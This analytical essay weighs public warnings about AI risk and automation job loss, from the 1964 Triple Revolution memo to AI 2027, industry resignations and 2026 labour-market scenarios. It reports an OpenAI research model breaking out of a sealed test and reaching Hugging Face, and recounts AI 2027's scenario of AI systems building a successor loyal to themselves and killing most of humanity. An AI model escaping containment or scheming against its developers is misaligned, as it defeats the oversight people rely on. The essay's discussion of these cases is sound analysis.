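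Nobody could have measured the Japanese threat in the same way in 1983, because the computers did not exist yet. But the Japanese worked in stages and presented their results to foreign visitors at conferences in 1984 and 1988. A government could also have released its own funding in stages, comparing the Japanese prototypes with the best ordinary computers on the market at each stage. From 1984 the US government paid panels of American scientists to assess Japanese technology, including computer science. Feigenbaum led one of these panels to Japan in 1992 to study expert systems and the Fifth Generation's results. By then the Strategic Computing Initiative had about a year left to run.

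## Safety warnings and the case for slowing down

People who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe also say the world is underreacting, but they usually want development to slow down or stop. They have to explain why so few people act on a danger that many claim to believe in. The best-known explanation comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who compares the public to people sitting in a room filling with smoke.

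### The room filling with smoke

The comparison comes from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Yudkowsky (2017) gives the results in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10 percent of the time. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. If each of the three had behaved as people did alone, the chance of all three staying silent would have been 0.25³, or less than 2 percent.

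Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look frightened, so each person acts calm and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to go. It works even though most alarms are false, which makes an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door.

He argues that AI will never set off such an alarm, because people can always explain an advance away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, part of what people learned was that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Even inventors can misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the two of them flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years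 before he oversaw one.

Yudkowsky also doubted that experts who put human-level AI decades away had worked out their estimates. At a conference where a panel of famous researchers had agreed that it was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave hesitant answers. The 352 researchers in one survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at all work within 44 years or within 121 years, depending on how the question was worded.

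He makes two modest requests in the essay. He wants researchers to start work at once on alignment, which means making an AI system's aims match what people want. He asks anyone who would rather wait to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they can, and to publish it. He does not ask anyone to slow AI down.

Even a small chance of disaster justifies a few hours of thought. But if no sign can show that powerful AI is near, none can show that it is far away either, and the argument would have been just as persuasive in 1970. It supports easy precautions much better than burdensome ones.

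Katja Grace, who led the survey of researchers, agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay. In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) replies that alarms don't reliably cure this paralysis even in fires. In a filmed repeat of the experiment, an alarm also rang, and the people sitting with actors still stayed put. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and left readily once someone in a vest told them to. She thinks alarms often work because an institution has a rule that everyone must leave, written long before any fire, when its writers had no reason to worry about looking scared.

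Grace also questions whether the experiment shows a bias at all. Three people who each think the smoke is probably harmless have more evidence between them than one person, and the smoke was in fact harmless. Those who stayed later said they thought it was steam or smog, or even a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Outside the laboratory, concern about the ozone layer and about genetic engineering spread gradually from a few worried scientists, with no single moment when everyone agreed.

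Events since then support parts of both essays. Yudkowsky expected people to keep disagreeing about how near powerful AI was, with sceptics pointing out that no AI could yet write a computer science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI can now do both, and people still disagree. Grace suggested that a warning from someone like Stephen Hawking would be more like a fire alarm than a technical milestone would. One man's resignation triggered the surge in public attention to AI risk in September 2026.

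### AI 2027 and how its forecasts have done

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, was much easier to check. It describes month by month how AI might go from unreliable assistants to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, AI companies keep racing after they catch their systems making a successor loyal to the systems themselves, and in 2030 AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons. In the other, developers slow down in time.

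The five writers of AI 2027 called it "not a recommendation or exhortation". They wanted to predict accurately and start a conversation, and they offered prizes for the best rival scenarios. Many readers took the title as a firm date, so in November 2025 the writers added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year but that their median estimates were later. These estimates are compatible because if 2027 has a 20 percent chance and every other year has less, the cumulative chance may not reach 50 percent until 2030 or later. Someone deciding how much to spend on precautions needs the cumulative chance more than the most likely year.

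Two of the writers later graded the predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). In February they found that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65 percent of the predicted speed, so a year of the scenario was taking about eighteen months. In July they raised the figure to about 75 percent after a preliminary look at newer data.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
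| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Rising through 2025 | Behind, mainly because the starting estimate was too high |

They scored their own predictions, and the score depends on some of the choices they made. If they had averaged individual predictions instead of categories, the February figure would have been 75 percent, or 84 percent using the median. The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the speed their 2025 model implied, but only 0.66 times the speed shown on their published graph, which contained an error. They disclosed all this and put every prediction in a public spreadsheet, which few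 people who issue warnings do.

They have also changed their forecasts in response to evidence. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. They define automated coding as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

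These grades measure how fast AI is improving and how AI companies are doing. They provide little evidence about whether AI systems will turn on the people who built them, which is the frightening part of the scenario. A reader could accept a grade of 75 percent, or even 100, and still think that outcome very unlikely.

### A ban, a resignation and a call to quit

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably" and strong public support for it. They include Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI.

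This is a far bigger request than Yudkowsky's in 2017, but the case for it depends less than one might expect on how soon superintelligence will arrive, because banning it now gives up very little if nobody can build it for fifty years. The ban would be hard to enforce because nobody knows exactly which experiments lead to superintelligence. Regulators would probably have to restrict some research that would otherwise have produced better medicines or software. The statement doesn't specify who would decide which research to restrict, or how much agreement counts as consensus.

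Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people had seen the posts within two days. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that they had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as the safety researcher Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received.

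Coxon's accusation implies that the companies should stop racing, but a company that accepted it would still have to decide how much to slow down and what to do if its rivals did not. Coxon was well placed to report what his colleagues believed, but he was speaking partly outside his expertise on whether they were right. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the idea that AI could wipe out humanity by 2030, but defends Coxon against false claims about his career and values his account of what people inside the companies think.

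Some of Coxon's colleagues backed him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. He also considered current models low-risk, as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) noted, so his estimate was about future systems. It did not include a policy recommendation.

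Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and published a plan to keep building. paddo concludes that they had never disagreed about the facts. Two people can think disaster equally likely and still choose opposite policies if they disagree about what would happen when one company stops. If a less careful rival would take its place, stopping might reduce the danger very little. But every company in the race can say this about the others, so many advocates of slowing down want governments to act on all of them at once.

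On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit the companies building the most advanced models, a step they could take without waiting for governments. By then David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

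When a company's best alignment researchers leave, they buy time if it can't replace them and slows down, but the danger grows if it continues at the same speed with fewer people checking its models. The public also loses a source of information. Hubinger's admission that there was no plan carried weight because he was still an employee. The employees who signed *Pacing the frontier* kept their jobs and asked for help in managing the speed of AI development.

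### Failed prophecies and predictions nobody can refute

Predictions of doom have a poor record. The political scientist John Mueller gives examples in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). After the First World War, a British prime minister said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, one of the most respected scholars of international relations, wrote that the world was moving towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Ten years later the Cold War was ending almost without a shot. By Mueller's account, alarmists moved on to Japan, China and terrorism before AI.

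The list shows that eminent people can be confidently wrong about catastrophe, but Mueller chose the failures, and some of those predictions may have failed because the warnings worked. Armies hardly used chemical weapons in the Second World War, partly because governments feared retaliation and had signed a treaty against their use. Nuclear powers set up hotlines and arms agreements because they were frightened. Mueller himself approvingly quotes a New York Times editorial arguing that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to", and people who want AI slowed would make the same argument.

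His other objection is harder to answer. Morgenthau made a claim that time could disprove, whereas if humanity is still here in 2036, someone who gave a 10 percent chance of extinction can claim to have been "90 percent right". A calculation supports him. Suppose a reader is evenly divided between a theory that puts the risk over ten years at 10 percent and another that puts it at 0.1 percent. The first theory gave survival a 90 percent chance and the second gave it 99.9 percent. After ten safe years, the reader's confidence in the first theory should fall only from 50 percent to

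0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 47 percent.

A decade of survival would therefore be almost no evidence about which theory was right, so sceptics could not claim much support from it. A better test is to ask for predictions that would come true sooner if the theory that predicts danger were correct. For example, someone who expects AI systems to deceive their makers could specify what investigators should find in next year's models, and what result would lower their estimate of the risk.

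The science writer Philip Ball thinks the public should not give such estimates special weight just because insiders make them. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. When CNN asked how AI could lead to extinction, Coxon pointed to a recent case in which an OpenAI model had broken out of a sealed test and got into the data platform Hugging Face. But Ball says he could have made up that story himself without any inside knowledge. He also complains that nobody asked how Hubinger had arrived at 10 percent.

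Ball is right to demand the reasoning behind warnings of extinction. An engineer who trains models knows a lot about what they can do, but extinction also depends on biology, military defences and how governments respond. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate, so that people ask how likely the machines are to kill everyone before asking why these companies should be trusted with them. He would rather have urgent laws against the fraud, child abuse images, copyright violations and political fakes that AI already makes possible.

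Ball is less convincing about the escaped model. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who explained that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball concludes that the company was at fault and the AI was not out of control. But much of Coxon's complaint was about careless companies with powerful models. A law requiring secure tests would make sense to both men.

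### Whose track record to trust

In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026), the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman answers the critics by comparing forecasters' records. He contrasts people who sound reasonable and are always wrong with people who sound mad and are always right. His example of the first kind is the commentator Ed Zitron, who declared in 2024 that generative AI had peaked. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found 25 wrong. Bregman's example of the second kind is Kokotajlo, who in 2021 foresaw that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots regularly.

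This comparison pairs one of the worst sceptics with one of the best forecasters, and a different pair could reverse the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve of the most prominent public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had graded five, four of them as wrong. Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and Elon Musk had expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Both men warn of catastrophe, so their predictions belong in any record of how well people worried about AI forecast. But prominent predictions are probably bolder than average, and five is a very small sample.

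Picking winners afterwards also makes luck look like skill. If 200 people published forecasts in 2021 and each had a 5 percent chance of being right by luck, about ten of them would seem skilled five years later. The fair test is whether a successful forecaster's next predictions are accurate. *AI 2027* was that test for Kokotajlo, because people already knew of his earlier success when he published it. By his own grading, progress in its first year was very fast but slower than he had predicted. That is a good result and much better than luck, though well short of always being right.

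Todd's wider comparison gives a more reliable picture than either set of examples. Todd writes that readers would have done well to assume that whatever AI company leaders predicted for six months' time would take six to eighteen months. Most other forecasters expected slower progress than occurred, though even they overestimated some things. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey whose respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81 percent.

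So insiders deserve more trust about AI's abilities than Ball allows. Bregman goes further and writes that the world is now five months ahead of *AI 2027*. He relies on an investigation inside Anthropic by METR, an independent group that tests AI models. In November 2026, METR found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from AI itself. Bregman's claim therefore applies only to the speed of AI research, and it doesn't contradict the earlier grade of 75 percent, which averaged many measures of progress in 2025.

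No forecaster has yet been tested on predictions of extinction. When Bregman discusses why the world still feels normal, he limits his praise to predictions of capabilities. Someone who correctly predicted chatbots has shown good judgement about technology, which is a reason to listen when they predict a catastrophe, but a catastrophe also depends on other things.

Bregman asks readers to take fairly ordinary steps. According to *Do we really need to panic about AI?* (Foster, 2026), the video version of Bregman's argument ends by asking people to call their representatives, protest, donate to AI safety organisations and talk to others. Foster finds this absurdly passive for anyone who really expects armageddon, and contrasts it with the athletes who took up arms against fascism in Spain. But a greater danger doesn't make drastic action more effective. Calling a senator takes ten minutes and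 might help a little, while violence would certainly do harm and probably discredit the cause. The weakness in Bregman's ending is that a call to panic doesn't specify which law people should ask for.

### Resilience instead of restriction

The most developed alternative to slowing down comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to learn to use a new technology and are especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. They think the slow pace will give people time to notice problems and correct them.

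Narayanan and Kapoor therefore object to policies that treat AI like nuclear weapons and try to keep it in a few hands. Such controls are hard to enforce, and they concentrate power. If one of the few permitted systems fails, everyone who relies on it suffers. They prefer resilience, meaning the capacity to limit damage and recover from it, whatever its source. Measures that build resilience include using AI to find software flaws before attackers do, requiring companies to report incidents, protecting whistleblowers and hiring more technical experts into government. Most of these are worth having whether powerful AI comes in two years or thirty, so people who disagree about when it will arrive can support them.

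Their forecast of slow change has held up for the economy as a whole, where the effects on growth and employment were still small in late 2026. It fits less well inside AI companies. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise around AI, but an AI company can put a new model to work on its own research within weeks, and METR found that this was already speeding up progress. Resilience also takes time to build. If AI can find flaws in software faster than hospitals and water companies can repair them, releasing the most capable models more slowly would make those defences more useful. Resilience can't help if a disaster kills everyone, which is why people who take the risk of extinction seriously still want restrictions.

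### What made a company stop

While people argued in public about slowing down, OpenAI twice paused some of its work. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Coxon's posts came three weeks later, so they cannot have caused this pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports a second, broader pause, in which the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

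The second pause began twelve days after Coxon resigned, when intense public scrutiny gave OpenAI an extra reason to be seen acting. It is impossible to tell how much that mattered. But the incident gave the company a specific fault to fix, which a general warning could not have done. OpenAI's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers around that training. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, or from staff to the public.

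This fits Grace's account of fire alarms. OpenAI did not need the world to agree that AI was dangerous, because someone with authority could order everyone to stop. The new halt system is also the kind of precaution she recommends, set up in advance so that nobody has to argue during an emergency about whether the danger is real.

The pauses were far smaller than what the signatories of the 2025 statement want. Each lasted about two weeks or less, and OpenAI resumed once it had dealt with the immediate problem. Better containment makes it safer to keep building more powerful models, but it does not slow the race that Coxon described and may even make companies more confident about racing. Waiting for an incident is also risky, because the next one might not be harmless enough to learn from, as this one was.

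METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, gives a stronger argument for slowing down than any of the public warnings. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which its models pursue aims that people did not intend. METR agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

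Models that are safe only because they lack ability will become less safe as they become more capable. If they were two years away from being dangerous at the old rate of progress, they would be only one year away at the doubled rate that METR found in November. Slowing down would restore some of that time, but the extra time would be much more useful if researchers spent it developing better tests for misalignment. As with the spy satellites in 1960, a measurement is most useful before the decision it could change. Outsiders would also need to see the results. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November investigation, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster.

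## Warnings of mass job loss in 1964 and since 2025

Governments count the unemployed every month, so a warning of mass job loss is much easier to check than a warning of extinction. In March 1964 a group of American writers, academics and activists warned President Lyndon Johnson that computers were making human labour unnecessary. Within two years the employment figures had contradicted them. Since 2025 the head of an AI company and a leading politician have given similar warnings about much more capable machines.

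### The memorandum to President Johnson

The group, which called itself the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and Michael Harrington, who had written a well-known book on poverty. Their three revolutions were in nuclear weapons, human rights and "cybernation", their word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. They told Johnson that neither Americans nor their leaders understood how large and fast these changes were.

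Most people get money to spend by working, and what they buy keeps other people in work. The committee thought that machines needing less and less labour would break this link, because people without jobs can't buy what the machines produce, and unsold goods lead to more job losses. It therefore asked the government to guarantee every person and family an adequate income as a right, whether or not they worked. It also wanted large programmes of education, housing and public works, and suggested that the government use its licensing power to regulate the speed of cybernation.

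Several figures seemed to support the warnings in "The Triple Revolution" (1964). Official unemployment had been at least 5.5 percent throughout the decade so far, and output per hour was rising by more than 3.5 percent a year. "The Triple Revolution" estimated that 8 million people without jobs wanted work, twice the official count of the unemployed. It predicted that unemployment among Black Americans would not fall substantially, and that private employers would create hardly any jobs in the coming years if computers spread through services as many experts expected.

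Many people shared these fears. The historian Andrew Meade McGee describes an "automation panic" among the press and the public in *Confronting Automation*. Johnson had asked Congress for a national commission on automation in his *Letter to the President of the Senate* on 9 March 1964, two weeks before the committee wrote to him. The committee thought such measures were bound to fall short.

### What the national commission found

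In August 1964, Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its 14 members included the union leader Walter Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and, from 1965, Thomas Watson of the computer maker IBM. *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission's report, rejected both the view that machines would soon make paid work obsolete and the complacent view that technology caused no serious social problems.

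They found that output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 2 percent a year before 1947 and 3.2 percent a year since. Much of the acceleration came from farming. Outside farming, the rate had risen only from 2 to 2.5 percent. They saw no sign of a sharp break and expected none in the next decade.

Their explanation of unemployment was arithmetical. Unemployment falls only if output grows faster than output per hour and the labour force combined, less any fall in working hours. The commission expected the labour force to grow by 1.9 percent a year. If output per hour kept rising by 2.8 percent, the rate including government workers, and hours kept falling by 0.3 percent, output would have to grow by

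2.8 + 1.9 − 0.3 = 4.4 percent a year

just to keep unemployment steady. Between 1953 and 1960 the economy had grown by only 2.4 percent a year, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 points would have prevented the rise in unemployment. Technology helped decide which workers lost their jobs, but total spending decided how many stayed out of work. "Technology eliminates jobs, not work," they wrote.

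The committee had also blamed a lack of spending, but it thought ordinary policy could not raise spending fast enough. The tax cuts that began in early 1964 tested that belief. By the time the commission reported, unemployment had fallen from 5.4 percent to about 4 percent.

Five of the commissioners, including Reuther, complained that the report lacked urgency. In December 1966, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books made a deeper objection by comparing workers to horses. The United States had about 20 million horses in 1910, and their numbers had always grown with the economy. A commission on horses in 1907 could have projected that trend and recommended more spending to keep them all employed, but no amount of spending could have saved their jobs once cars and tractors arrived. The reviewer added that horses would have kept prospering if they owned shares. If machines could do most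 work more cheaply than people, the main problem would be how to divide income between workers and the owners of machines, and the reviewer thought the commission had avoided this problem.

### What happened to jobs and to the proposals

Unemployment averaged 5.2 percent in 1964, 3.8 percent in 1966 and 3.5 percent in 1969. Private employers added more than nine million jobs in those five years. Unemployment among Black and other nonwhite workers fell from 9.6 to 6.4 percent, still about twice the rate for white workers. Spending on the Vietnam War helped in the later years, which partly supports the committee's argument that military spending was propping up employment. But its prediction of mass unemployment was wrong, because computers in the 1960s could not have replaced most workers whatever the government did.

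The commission had rejected the committee's forecast but still recommended a floor under family incomes to reduce poverty. Nearly 35 million Americans were poor in 1963, and about half of them lived in households whose main earner worked full-time. An income floor would help those families even if computers eliminated no jobs. The commission also wanted the government to provide useful work for people who could not find any, 14 years of free education, a national computer system for matching workers to jobs, and permanent help for families who moved from declining areas.

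Congress adopted few of these proposals in full. It paid for public jobs on a large scale in the 1970s and ended the programme in the early 1980s. The federal government tested guaranteed incomes in several experiments, and in 1970 the House passed President Nixon's plan for a minimum income for families with children, but the Senate did not. In 1975 Congress created the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supplements low wages and pays nothing to people without earnings. The credit strengthened the link between work and income that the committee had considered obsolete.

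### Retraining as a precaution that governments could have tested

Congress had already taken one precaution against automation. The Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962 funded courses for workers with outdated skills, and later increasingly for the poor. Evidence could settle whether the courses raised people's earnings.

It was hard to tell whether the training raised earnings, because people often sign up for training after a bad year. Suppose a machinist who normally earns $6,000 is laid off and earns $4,000, takes a course and then earns $6,000 again. Comparing his earnings before and after would suggest that the course raised them by $2,000, although he might have recovered without it. Choosing trainees by lottery from a pool of applicants would have solved the problem, because the earnings of those not chosen would have shown what happened without training. But Ashenfelter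 and Card point out that Congress replaced the programme about ten years later without any clear experimental test of it. They studied the successor programme and estimated that it raised men's earnings by about $300 a year, but this estimate depended on their assumptions about how people came to enrol. Their estimates for women were larger and more reliable.

Later evidence is discouraging for workers displaced by automation. *Does Federally Funded Job Training Work?*, by Andersson, Holzer and colleagues, examined a more recent federal programme in two states and found moderate gains in employment and earnings for adults in general, but none for dislocated workers, the programme's term for people laid off from their jobs. A government that responds to a warning about AI by paying for more of the same courses may therefore spend a lot and help few of the workers AI displaces.

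### Amodei, Buttigieg and three scenarios

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. He said that most people were unaware of this and that AI companies had a duty to be honest about it. Pete Buttigieg's *We Are Still Underreacting on AI* followed the next month but, unlike the Ad Hoc Committee, did not propose a particular policy. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer and others have since addressed office workers directly.

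Anthropic's economists described such a disruption in much more detail in September 2026. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) divides workers into a "cognitive" group (managers, professionals, and sales and office staff) and everyone else. In the paper, AI takes over or speeds up some of the cognitive group's tasks. Output rises, but some of those workers lose their jobs and need time to find work elsewhere. The economists calculate three versions of 2030 from different assumptions about AI's abilities and use.

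| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all tasks affected by AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment, compared with mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
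| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

NPR summarised the extreme scenario as nearly 14 percent of workers losing their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them finding new ones. The table gives about the same result. Cognitive jobs make up roughly 62 percent of employment in the model, so losing 21.5 percent of them would displace about 13 percent of all workers. Unemployment rises by only 8 points, which means the other 5 percent have found different work.

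Amodei's forecast is more pessimistic than his own economists' extreme scenario. In that scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent by January 2030, near the bottom of his range and near the end of his five-year period. If wages adjust slowly, it reaches 15.2 percent, still well below the 20 percent at the top of his range. His co-founder Jack Clark told NPR that AI would keep improving very fast but spread through the economy more slowly.

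However, the model may understate the danger. It leaves out advances in robotics. It also leaves out what worried people most in 1964, that workers who lose their jobs would spend less and put other people out of work. And it assumes that a displaced accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. But it also omits political resistance, which could make the effects smaller.

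In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher. The 1966 reviewer illustrated this problem with horses that owned shares, although in this scenario workers outside the cognitive group do very well. Korinek and colleagues calculate that giving cognitive workers about 9 percent of GDP would restore their income and leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off.

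The scenarios come without probabilities, so anyone who wants to compare the danger with a threshold for action has to get a probability elsewhere.

### What the job figures can show so far

Korinek and colleagues describe the effects of AI on the labour market so far as "relatively muted". They say the effects may stay small, or a much larger change may only just be starting, and it is too early to tell which from the overall figures. The model assumes that in mid-2026 AI could help with about 14 percent of tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of those, or 1.4 percent of all work. The three scenarios start from the same point and hardly diverge before 2028, so all three would predict low unemployment in 2026.

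If AI is already eliminating jobs, the effect should appear first in occupations with many tasks it can do, which researchers call exposed. One common measure gives a task a score of 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if it would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. A high score means AI could help with the work, but employers may still need as many people.

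The best-known evidence comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), which used payroll records from millions of Americans. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. This fits Amodei's warning about entry-level work. But the decline may partly reflect the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and cutbacks at technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing workers within the same firm, though a firm short of money may stop hiring beginners regardless of AI.

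Other studies found smaller effects. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, although employers seemed to be hiring fewer young people for those jobs. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark in the first two years after ChatGPT's release.

These results are compatible because young people in exposed occupations are a small group. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 hold 8 percent of all jobs and a fifth of those jobs are highly exposed. A 13 percent loss of the exposed jobs would then be 0.08 × 0.2 × 0.13, or about 0.2 percent of all jobs. A loss of that size could seriously harm the start of many careers while barely changing the national unemployment rate.

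Another possible sign is workers' share of national income, which fell to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026). (The model starts from 60 percent because it uses a different measure of the share.) But the share had been shrinking since long before AI could have affected it, so one low quarter is weak evidence.

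### Policies that do not depend on the forecast

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that separates measures worth taking in almost any scenario from measures to prepare for unemployment of about 10 percent or higher. Some of the measures are useful whatever causes the job losses.

The clearest case is repairing unemployment insurance, which the next recession will require even if AI has nothing to do with it. Many American states run it on old computer systems that took months to deliver emergency payments during the pandemic and paid out billions of dollars in error. Benefits already last longer when a state's unemployment is high, but these extensions often start late, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency ones. Anthropic suggests making extensions automatic and uniform across states, and cites evidence from the last two big downturns that longer benefits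 did little to discourage people from looking for work.

An automatic trigger also lets people who expect 4 percent unemployment and people who expect 20 percent agree today on what should happen at 10 percent. The rule costs very little if unemployment stays low, so it is worth adopting even if high unemployment is very unlikely.

Anthropic mainly uses the unemployment rate as its trigger, but its economists found that job losses depend heavily on how quickly wages fall. When they let wages adjust freely in the extreme scenario, unemployment was only 3.1 percent, while cognitive wages were 42 percent lower than without AI. A trigger of 10 percent unemployment would never be reached in that economy. Unemployment also stays below 5 percent in the substantial scenario. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages, underemployment and workers' share of income, but a law would have to specify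 which of these counts and at what level.

Unemployment insurance also doesn't cover many of the people Amodei warned about. Americans generally need to have worked to qualify, so a graduate who can't find a first job gets nothing. Anthropic would give such people a separate monthly payment once unemployment reached about 10 percent, but by then some of them might have been looking for work for years.

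Collecting better statistics is another cheap step, and the 1966 reviewer praised the commission for requesting them. Korinek and colleagues point out that their scenarios depend on measurable quantities, such as how many firms use AI and how long displaced workers take to find jobs. Anthropic wants AI companies, itself included, to report how customers use their systems and what happens to their workforces.

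Making it easier to change occupation would help in every scenario too. In ordinary times, only 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who find a job find one outside cognitive work. Licensing rules are one obstacle, since about 24 percent of American workers hold a licence or certificate. Anthropic cites research suggesting that such rules reduce employment and raise prices without making people better off overall. The evidence is more mixed for wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. An American study found that it paid for itself, but results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

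Other measures make sense only for certain kinds of disruption. Tax credits for companies that keep their staff can save jobs during a temporary shock, but they prolong failing arrangements if the change is permanent. Rules to slow the replacement of workers, which Anthropic would support at around 10 percent unemployment, would give up useful gains if most displaced people could quickly find other work. Anthropic also proposes giving all Americans an investment account, starting early so that the money can grow. At a 7 percent return, $1,000 would grow to about $3,870 in twenty years but only about $1,310 in four, so the accounts would do little for anyone who loses a job by 2030.

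A universal basic income paid for by new taxes depends most on the forecast. Clark told NPR that with growth as fast as in the extreme scenario, "policymakers should get ready to spend." They would have less to spend than he implies, because governments tax wages more heavily than profits. If the government takes 30 percent of income from work and 15 percent of income from capital, tax revenue in the extreme scenario is only about 20 percent higher, even though GDP is 32 percent higher. The extra revenue would cover around two fifths of the cost of compensating cognitive workers. The rest would have to come from new taxes, and Anthropic says it is not yet ready to recommend any.

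### Warnings from the companies that sell AI

Amodei's warning that AI will replace office staff is also an advertisement to their employers. The policies his company recommends would also leave governments to pay for most of the damage. Anthropic has pledged $350 million to work on solutions, according to Gizmodo. Compensating cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would cost about $4 trillion a year. In 2025, Amodei suggested that the government might take 3 percent of AI companies' revenue and redistribute it. That would have raised $3 billion a year from the $100 billion in combined annual revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July 2026.

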